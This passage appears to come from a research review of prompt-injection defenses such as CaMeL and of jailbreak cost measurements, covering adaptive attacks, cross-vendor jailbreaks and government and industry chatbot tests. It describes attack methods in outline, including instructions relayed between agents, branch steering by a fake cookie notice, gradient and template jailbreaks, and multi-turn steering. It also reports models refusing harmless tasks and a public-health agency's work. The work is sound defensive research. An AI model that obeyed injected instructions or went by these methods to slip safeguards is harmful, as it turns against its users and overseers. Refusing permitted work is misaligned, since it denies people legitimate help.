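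Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) divided the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents, in which one agent takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to others. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks on each of five models from three companies. An attack counted as successful if the agents carried out the attacker's goal.

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL |
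|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on all five models without any retraining, but GPT-4.1 completed half as many tasks with it. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell 13 points with no measurable security gain, because the model had already resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 frequently refused harmless tasks in this test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%.

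Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write the whole program before any model had read the data. An unprotected agent that finds something unexpected in an email can take an extra step, while CaMeL can only follow a branch that the program already contains. Stronger models anticipate more of these cases, so the number of lost tasks will probably keep falling as models improve.

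The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model never receives the output itself. They only have to do this once for each set of tools, and they can reuse the descriptions with the next model.

#### Where one agent hands over to another

CaMeL's protection carried over to new models more easily than to a new arrangement of agents. All the attacks in the table that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. For example, an agent would read a web page containing a hidden instruction and include the page's contents in a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction.

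Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything that comes from a tool from entering the instruction channel. No attack then succeeded on any of the five models, but completion rates fell further for all of them, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

These tests used no policies on what data an action may contain, so they measured only the protection that the fixed plan provides. A policy that stops private files from going to strangers would add protection but probably also block additional useful work.

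#### Agents that click on a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. To plan everything in advance, the planning model had to write about 40 branches per task, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents.

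The policy check is also much weaker here. "Send this email to this address" has a clear meaning that a policy can use, but a click at a certain point on the screen could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement resembling a cookie notice could lead an agent to an attacker's site without the agent leaving its plan, which they call branch steering. An independent model could confirm what is on the screen, but this safeguard works only if the attack does not transfer to that model. That is a risky assumption, because the altered photographs fooled ten commercial systems.

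#### Running costs and upkeep

Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls and that an assistant reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They work for a security company and partly rely on its internal tests, so their estimates deserve some caution. Willison points out that the quarantined model has the easier job and could be smaller, which would reduce the cost.

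Policies may be the larger burden, because every tool needs one, and Tallam and Miller expect firms with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest three levels of checking: almost none for reading a calendar, a quick confirmation for moving a file if untrusted data is involved, and strong approval always for sending money. This would also reduce the number of approval requests. Willison worries that people who see too many will click yes without reading.

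### What a fixed plan leaves open

In the email scenario from the public competition, an assistant running CaMeL would not mark the message about the contract deadline as read unless the plan included that step. But if the quarantined model read all the messages together, the instruction hidden in the marketing message could still make it leave the deadline out of the summary. A better plan would have that model summarize each message separately, so that the marketing message could affect only its own summary.

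*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar problem with replies. If the quarantined model drafts an answer to an attacker's email, the attacker may be able to influence the draft. The user could end up sending private information, or another prompt injection, to colleagues. The attack leaves the plan intact, because the user did ask for a reply.

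Some requests do not fit a fixed plan. If a user says "do whatever the client asks in this email", the instructions are in the untrusted text, and the planning model cannot list the steps without reading it. CaMeL also trusts the user, so it does not protect against malicious prompts that the user pastes in or against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

The interpreter itself can contain mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that it can lose track of influence in some programs, for instance when untrusted data decides which of two trusted values the program uses. Such a flaw is more useful to an attacker if many companies run the same interpreter. Unlike a weakness in a model, however, it is an ordinary software bug that engineers can fix once for everyone.

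### Adaptive attacks and layered defenses

High scores on fixed sets of attacks have often been misleading. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) at the research group FAR.AI attacked a pipeline of filters and a safety-trained model. Conventional attacks had never succeeded against it, but theirs succeeded 71% of the time, and attacks they developed on a different system succeeded 33% of the time.

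The pipeline was built in a laboratory, with smaller models than a commercial product would use. But its filters could block 15% of harmless requests, far more than customers would tolerate, which should have made it harder to beat. The 33% is especially relevant to shared defenses because the bulk attacker in the cost model needed only 22%.

The 71% result depended on attackers learning which layer had blocked a failed attempt. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that all refusals look the same and take the same time. They also advise companies not to use publicly available models as filters, because attackers can practice on them. That advice makes filters harder to share, since a free public filter would spare small developers the cost of building one but would also give every attacker a copy.

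The objection is stronger against some defenses than others. The 4.4% figure for Anthropic's 2025 filters and the main results for the draft-model safeguard come from fixed sets of attacks, so they provide little evidence about how these defenses would fare against a determined opponent. Anthropic's bounty programs provide much better evidence, because people spent thousands of hours adapting their attacks to the filters.

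#### Permissions that do not rely on the model

Permissions enforced by code meet the objection differently, because they work even when an attack on the model succeeds. If an assistant has no permission to send mail, even an attacker who knows everything about its model cannot make it send any. Willison contrasts this with a filter that catches 99% of attacks, arguing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade." He is right about attackers who can keep trying until one attempt gets through, but a filter that stops 99% of attacks would still make the bulk attacker in the cost model lose money.

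Dongol has proved a version of the argument with a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and permissions but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing that an attacker could not have learned from the imaginary one. The proof shows that the agent is secure, whichever instructions its model follows, if the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. It assumes that each injection triggers only one action and that when the model complies does not depend on the secrets.

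These proofs depend on when the agent loses permissions and on exactly what the user approves. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the power to send mail, an injection in the email can send the secret out before that power is removed. If the user approves "sending a reply," an injection can use that approval to send private data before the real reply goes out. If the user approves the exact text, an injected message can go out only if it is identical to that text. Even then, an attacker who can observe when the agent sends messages may learn whether the secret matches the approved text.

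The proof covers leaks of information but not other harm, such as deleting a file or hiding a deadline. It also requires a plan written in advance, so it does not apply to agents that choose each step as they go. An agent that can do nothing would also pass, so someone still has to test whether the product is useful.

An adaptive attacker will target whatever the permissions still allow, as with the cookie notice. The code's guarantee limits the worst outcome but doesn't make the agent's answers trustworthy. Developers still have to rely on filters and training against jailbreaks.

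### Choosing among the options

| Defense | What a new model requires | Cost to users | What a single failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter trained from a written list, with a probe | A new probe and a retest | About 1 query in 2,000 refused, 1% more computing | Forbidden answers from every product where the same jailbreak works |
| Draft-model safeguard | A test that attacks on the new model still affect the small one | About 2 in 100 harmless prompts refused | Any protected model that the same jailbreak can beat |
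| CaMeL | A test of how well the new model plans | 13 to 40 points fewer tasks completed in the team tests, more model calls | Actions that the plan and policy allow, or every user of the interpreter if it has a bug |
| Withdrawing tools before the agent reads untrusted text | Nothing in the permissions | The agent cannot use those tools later in the task | Whatever the remaining tools can reach |
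| User approval of each exact action | Nothing in the approval step | Frequent interruptions | One action, if the user approves it carelessly |

Unlike adversarial training, none of these defenses requires expensive retraining for each model. They do require ongoing testing and policy work, and they make the system less useful. Filters suit chatbots, whose main danger is what they write, while limits on actions are more useful for agents that handle money or private files.

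The two kinds of defense also work well together. Suppose a filter misses 5% of prompt injections and an agent's permissions rule out 90% of the actions that attackers want. If an attack's wording is unrelated to the action it requests, only 0.5% of attacks succeed. Attackers who know the permissions will request only allowed actions, which brings their success rate back up to 5%. But they still can't make the agent take the actions that the company ruled out, even with an attack that transfers perfectly from another model.

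## Measurements of what attack and defense cost as both grow

Most tests of attacks fix the attacker's effort, for instance at 15 attempts, and count successes. They do not show which side gains when attackers make more attempts and developers do more training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group FAR.AI, varied both. It tests by experiment what Garfinkel and Dafoe asked in theory, whether higher spending on both sides favors attack or defense.

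### Attack and defense computing on one chart

The main experiments used ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers for six tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. An attack succeeded if the model labeled an input correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterward. The researchers repeated part of the work on the newer Qwen2.5 family.

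The main attack added ten word fragments to the end of an input and improved them step by step using the model's gradients. Zou, Wang and colleagues used this method in 2023 to find strings that work on many requests. Howe and colleagues instead searched for a separate string for each input, which makes the attack stronger, but there is no particular reason to expect each string to work elsewhere.

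The defense was adversarial training. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training tends to reduce it in image systems.

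Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. Before adversarial training, the attack on the film review task succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another with one-fiftieth as many parameters. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computing that they used more in total.

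The study's central chart combines the two sides' spending. The horizontal axis is the computing a developer has spent on adversarial training. The vertical axis is the computing an attacker then needs to reach a 2% success rate. Both scales are logarithmic, so each line on the chart is roughly

attack computing needed = k·(training computing)ˢ

where s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. If s is 1, an attacker who doubles spending whenever the developer does will stay at 2%. If s is below 1, the attacker pulls ahead. With an invented slope of 0.5, a developer who spends 16 times as much forces the attacker to spend only four times as much, so an attacker who also spends 16 times as much has four times what they need.

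All the slopes were below 1, so for any one model, the attacker gained an advantage as both sides used more compute. But the lines for larger models were more favorable to the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if developers keep increasing both model size and adversarial training, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending.

The extrapolation is open to doubt for several reasons. The largest model had 11.6 billion parameters, the chart covers one attack and one defense, and most of the data comes from classifiers rather than chatbots. Howe and colleagues note that developers have ways to generate training attacks with less compute, which could improve the slopes for defenders. Every step of the attack also runs the target model, so attacking a larger model takes more compute even if it is no harder to fool. Before adversarial training, Qwen2.5 models of different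 sizes took similar numbers of steps to attack. An attacker who develops the attack on a small model and transfers it to a large one needs only enough compute to attack the small model, so the defender loses that part of the advantage.

The chart also cannot show which side spends more overall, because it compares the one-time cost of training a model with the cost of attacking a single input at a 2% chance of success. The attacker would need to attack about 50 such inputs to expect one success, while the training protects every input the model receives.

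### Robustness to unfamiliar attacks

The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against the gradient attack, which put its string at the end of the input, and then changed the attack in three ways.

- **A weaker method.** BEAST, which builds a string piece by piece without using gradients, lost much of its effect on trained models of every size.
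- **A moved string.** When the researchers inserted the string nine-tenths of the way through the input, larger models kept most of their protection. Smaller ones improved more slowly with training, and some stopped improving.
- **A string placed first.** No model size was reliably protected. The researchers ran this test only once per model because of its expense.

They also trained models against random strings and then attacked them with the gradient method. The attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and larger models benefited less. Developers therefore seem to get more from training on the strongest attack they have.

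Moving a string to the front of an input takes the attacker almost no effort. A developer could add such inputs to the training data, but would have to anticipate them first, and each addition makes training more expensive. The result for moved strings is more encouraging because it suggests that larger models learn something more general about attacks than their position in the input.

### Cheap and expensive ways to attack the same model

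In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing three kinds of jailbreak used on ten small open models. The first wraps the request in a randomly chosen ready-made template, such as a role-play. In the second, another language model reads each refusal and rewrites the request. The third is the gradient search. For each kind, they tracked the share of harmful requests that had succeeded as the computing used increased, allowing up to ten steps per request. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

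The table shows how much computation an attack needed to succeed on half the requests, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request. A dash means the attack never reached that success rate.

| Target model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | – | – | 52 |
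| Tulu 3, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | – | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, same size, extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model cost 20 times as much to attack with gradient search but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Most of the twentyfold increase is the cost of running a model with about 15 times as many parameters. Templates still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten tries, compared with 99% on the smallest model. Attackers can choose their method, so the cost of attacking a model is the cost of the cheapest method that works.

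More training did not always make models harder to attack either. The final version of Tulu 3 took half as much effort to attack with templates as an earlier version trained only on example answers. Extra safety training made Qwen3 somewhat harder to attack with templates and rewriting, but the success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the safety training included only attacks in ordinary language. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that robustness carries over to some new attacks but not others.

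To test transfer, the researchers developed attack strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where they succeeded 15% of the time. The success rate stopped rising after the first few search steps, so a longer search on the small model would not have helped much. Per unit of computing, transfer achieved nearly four times as much success as gradient search run directly on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but templates sent directly to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 achieved more than four times as much as transfer. These ratios are rough because the targets differ, but they suggest that transfer saves computing mainly in comparison with direct gradient search, a compute-intensive method that few attackers would choose.

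Computing is hardly an obstacle to attacking models this small. Gradient search on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. The study did not test commercial models with filters, where a skilled person's time is likely to cost far more than the computing.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks got answers to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

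The two times measure somewhat different work. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes exclude the time originally spent discovering it. The later system required a new attack, so some of the fortyfold increase comes from the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. The defender still gains, because many more people can copy an attack than can invent one. But the comparison covers only two systems, which the institute does not name, and the institute warns that progress elsewhere has been much more limited.

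Davies (2025), leader of the institute's attack team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute attributes these differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. Using data from the spring 2025 public competition, it found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

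By 2026, it also took longer to get at least one company's models to comply with cybercrime requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the institute's team took about six hours in the spring to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, describes several further rounds of testing. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybercrime, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long hacking tasks without noticeably reducing the model's ability. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

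Outsiders would probably have needed longer, because OpenAI let the institute's testers see the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the filter's result for each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees none of this and may lose their account while experimenting. The testers were also experts, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

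OpenAI also disclosed part of what it spent on defense, more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class processors to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. The best attack from this search let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 83% when the safeguards blocked nothing. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none. The institute's jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's hacking ability, so a few experts with inside information may still find attacks that a million-dollar search did not find.

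### Whether gains last from one version to the next

An improvement to a model's defenses is worth less if the next version loses it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested for such losses in three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and two automated attack methods. In one, an attacking model wrote a single persuasive rewording of the request. In the other, called tree search, it wrote several versions, kept the promising ones and developed them further. An attack counted as a success if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

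| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, if the model answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One persuasive rewording, if the model answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst overall. Persuasion needed about 237 requests per success on Fable 5 but only 13 on Fable 5.1. The two models' tree search results are much closer when unanswered attempts are excluded. Fable 5 answered only 56% of attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. This accounts for part of Fable 5's apparent robustness to tree search, but not for the difference in persuasion.

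The comparison has a serious weakness because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a newer attacking model, and a better attacker would make any target look weaker. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. In support of this, tree search's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker alone would not cause. He has not rerun the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

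Robustness to jailbreaks and robustness to prompt injections can also change in opposite directions between model versions. Fable 5.1 resisted the replayed injections from public competitions better than Fable 5 did, but it appears easier to persuade. A company that upgraded to get better resistance to one kind of attack could therefore become more exposed to the other.

OpenAI's models improved over roughly the same period. On its tests of cybercrime jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the share of indirect prompt injections that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so an attacker who needed about 27 attempts per success would now need about 480. These are OpenAI's own tests, but the jailbreak evaluations included some attackers that were not used in training,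 and Astra improved against those too.

Developers therefore have to repeat part of their defensive work for every version. They have to test each one against several kinds of attack and sometimes restore protection that an earlier version had. Attackers have to retest too, but with automation this takes little effort. Franco ran the attacks using open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters and no human expert. On both Fable models, more than half of the successful tree searches had worked by the first step.

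### The price per target

Most of these measurements give the cost of a first success on one model, which is F in the cost model. An attacker who can reuse the result pays less per target. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the institute's 10-minute jailbreak costs about $33 and the seven-hour one $1,400. That increase makes an attack on a single target worth $500 unprofitable. But the bulk attacker in the cost model can spread the fortyfold increase over 200 such targets, so the transfer rate needed rises only from 2.0% to 3.4%.

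Reuse has a similar effect on FAR.AI's chart. If one attack works on 200 models, the attacker's effort per target is 1/200 of the figure on the chart. With the invented slope of 0.5, a developer would have to increase adversarial training by a factor of 200², or 40,000, to restore the original effort per target. With a slope of 0.9, the factor would be about 360. If the attack works on only 30 of the 200 models, the factor falls to 900 at a slope of 0.5. The strings in the FAR.AI study would probably work on fewer models than that, because the researchers made each one for a single input on a single model.

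A universal jailbreak can be reused even if it doesn't transfer between models. Every customer of a hosted model uses the same weights and often the same filters, so one jailbreak can serve many people until the developer fixes it. The institute's hours are best understood as the time needed to find a jailbreak, and they don't measure how long it keeps working.

The defender's costs are harder to find in this research. Only Howe and colleagues put both sides' spending on the same scale. The institute does not know or does not publish what the companies paid to turn 10 minutes into seven hours, and OpenAI's figure covers only its automated search. OpenAI says its cybercrime safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones did, but acknowledges that they also interfere with users' legitimate work. Users can retry blocked requests on a less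 capable model.

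## Records from deployed products

If transfer gives attackers a lasting advantage, we would expect one attack to work on several companies' deployed products, each company to take time to repair its own, and criminals to exploit many products before the repairs arrive. The public record has good examples of attacks that work across products, but very few dates for repairs and little evidence that criminals exploited many products before they were repaired.

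### Jailbreaks that reached several companies

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is the clearest case. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the companies responsible. In April 2025 it described a jailbreak that worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. A second jailbreak, from a different person, worked on all of them except Meta AI. Both used several messages of ordinary conversation, and each used almost the same wording across the services it worked on, so this is close to attack transfer in the strict sense.

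CERT/CC published the note on April 25. The table shows how much warning each company had.

| Company | Date told | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Dated March 27 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | April 8 | 17 | None |

CERT/CC reports that various companies changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but it does not name them or say when they made the changes. The dates in its note therefore do not show how long repairs took. The list of affected products is also uncertain. CERT/CC includes DeepSeek among the services that the first jailbreak worked on but records its status as "not affected." DeepSeek's statement calls the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected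 but gives no notification date for Microsoft.

The bulk attacker in the cost model needed eleven days to recover the cost of an attack, so 50 days would have been plenty. But a jailbreaker doesn't earn $500 from every system the jailbreak works on. They want a forbidden answer, and getting it from eight chatbots is worth little more than getting it from one. Transfer lets them switch to any of seven other services after one company fixes its own. CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks low severity on their own.

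The note also can't show how common such attacks are, because people report jailbreaks that worked, and they have more reason to contact a coordinator when a jailbreak works on eight services than when it works on one. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published three months earlier, lists only one product.

*Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes a later case involving two companies, in which malicious instructions stay concealed until the system decrypts them in a protected computing environment. Ordinary encrypted text is usually easy for a filter to identify as unreadable, unlike the disguised prompts in the theorem about filters. A company could therefore block unreadable input, but this would also block some legitimate uses of encryption.

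### How long jailbreaks keep working

In July 2026 a researcher, working with people from the institute that runs CERT/CC, described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in December, about five months later, the researcher claimed that a jailbreak still worked and that the company was not answering emails. This is one side's account of one company, so it's weak evidence of how quickly the industry usually responds.

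0DIN, which pays outsiders for reports of flaws in AI models, gives more systematic figures in *One jailbreak made headlines*. It tested known jailbreaks on successive Anthropic models and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Many old attacks therefore stop working as a company releases new models, which makes an attacker's collection of jailbreaks less useful. The decline is a less reliable sign that newer models resist new attacks. Franco's automated attackers, which wrote new jailbreaks, did better against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5.

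The figure of 11 is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 partway through its tests. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. 0DIN traces the directive to a jailbreak that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a few days earlier. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic classified the jailbreak as potentially narrow and not universal.

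A single jailbreak can therefore seriously harm a company and its customers even if it doesn't transfer to anyone else's model. The cost model leaves out this harm because it counts only what attackers take from each target. This harm also gives a researcher with a powerful jailbreak a reason to be careful about publishing it.

A technique announced the following month supposedly worked on all the leading models, but its details were withheld. The claim could be true, given that the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the same text worked on every model, which would be transfer in the strict sense, or whether somebody adapted it for each one. Withholding the details keeps them from criminals but also prevents other researchers from counting how often the technique fails.

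### Tests of several chatbots

Every product in a test can fail without one attack working on all of them, as two connected studies show. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN opened accounts on ten popular chatbots, posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, eight of the ten were willing to help, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused. *Ten of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning advice* describes how Mindgard, a security company, manipulated the remaining two over several messages.

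All ten products failed, though no attack had to transfer from one model to another. The "ten of ten" figure combines two tests. Eight chatbots failed when the testers simply posed as users, and the other two failed only under a deliberate attack.

#### The US Government Accountability Office

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same limitation. GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of 2026 and released the results in November. It randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to one about the electrical grid. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot gave information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO checked the answers through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

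Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but GAO got around them with common techniques. GAO adds that the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO used two scenarios, so it did not run the same attack on all four products. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each chatbot once and did not disclose which chatbot gave which answers. The companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

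It is still worrying that all four chatbots failed GAO's test. If each had only a 50% chance of failing in a session like GAO's, all four would have failed about 6% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards that spring, but it does not show whether getting past one chatbot's safeguards would have helped with the next.

#### Cisco

Cisco, which makes network equipment and sells AI security software, came closer to measuring transfer. In *Proprietary Problems*, which Cisco published in May, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. They also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Cisco's own evaluation process labeled an attack successful if it met the attacker's objective. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Cisco said it tested every model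 with the same collections of prompts.

| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The single prompts allow a fair comparison because every model received the same ones. But the success rates don't show how much the models' failures overlap. About 44 of the 2,006 prompts succeeded against Opus 4.5 and about 55 succeeded against GPT-5.4. The share of the 44 that also worked on GPT-5.4 could be anywhere from zero to 100%. Cisco could settle this by publishing which prompts worked on which models.

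The conversations suggest that an attacker would gain far more by switching models than by switching strategies. Averaged over all 15 models, the five conversational strategies each succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time. With any one strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points. The conversations cannot strictly measure transfer, because the attacker adapted to each model.

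These figures describe models without the filters and instructions that companies add to their products. The prompts covered hate speech, profanity and unlicensed professional advice as well as violence, so a successful attack was not necessarily dangerous. Conley and Chang caution that they deliberately chose difficult prompts, and that their rates do not estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

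*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), published in July, reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Here too, the attacker adapted to each product. The success rate of up to 88% in the article's headline matches the May result for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, which covers all topics rather than biological weapons alone. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak, so the same safeguards can let an attacker through and stop a public health agency.

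#### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject, such as chemical weapons or cybercrime. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

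Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every subject and $24 for cybercrime alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

This is the best evidence here on whether jailbreaks transfer between current products' safeguards. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, but none was universal on the two stronger ones. Some may still have worked on individual requests to the stronger models, since a jailbreak that succeeded on half of the requests would not have counted as universal. FAR.AI also relied on popular techniques, while the British institute's experts, who had inside information, did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker limited to public techniques would apparently have to target the less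 protected models. The public competitions suggest the same for prompt injections.

### Real misuse and the missing mass attacks

Records of what criminals have done differ from these tests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains eight case studies, including three on scams and four on covert influence operations. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings, and users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with one company's model. In these cases people used a chatbot as a tool. None involves a criminal who planted one prompt injection and collected money from many companies' agents, as the bulk attacker in the cost model would.

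The number of hidden instructions on the web is not enough to show how much harm they do. Suppose attackers plant instructions on 10,000 pages and agents read 1,000 of them. If the agents obey 1% of the instructions they read, ten attacks succeed against the model. If only two of those ten agents have permission to do anything valuable, two attacks cause losses. Reports of 10,000 attacks and of two victims could therefore both be right. Losses could also rise without any new pages if agents read more of the existing ones, obeyed more often, or had more permissions.

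**Low profit** may be one reason so few losses are known. Florêncio and Herley use it to explain why expected attacks don't happen in ordinary computing, and it fits agents that can read a calendar but cannot send money. If this explanation is correct, losses should grow as users give their agents more valuable permissions, even if the models become no easier to fool.

There is better direct evidence for attacks that take less effort than fooling a model. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three security researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and could then reach the company's internal code. They exploited a flaw in an image decoder and a mistake in the company's login system, so they didn't have to fool a model. The decoder was part of an image program in the software that ran OpenAI's public forum, and the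 Debian operating system was missing a security fix for it.

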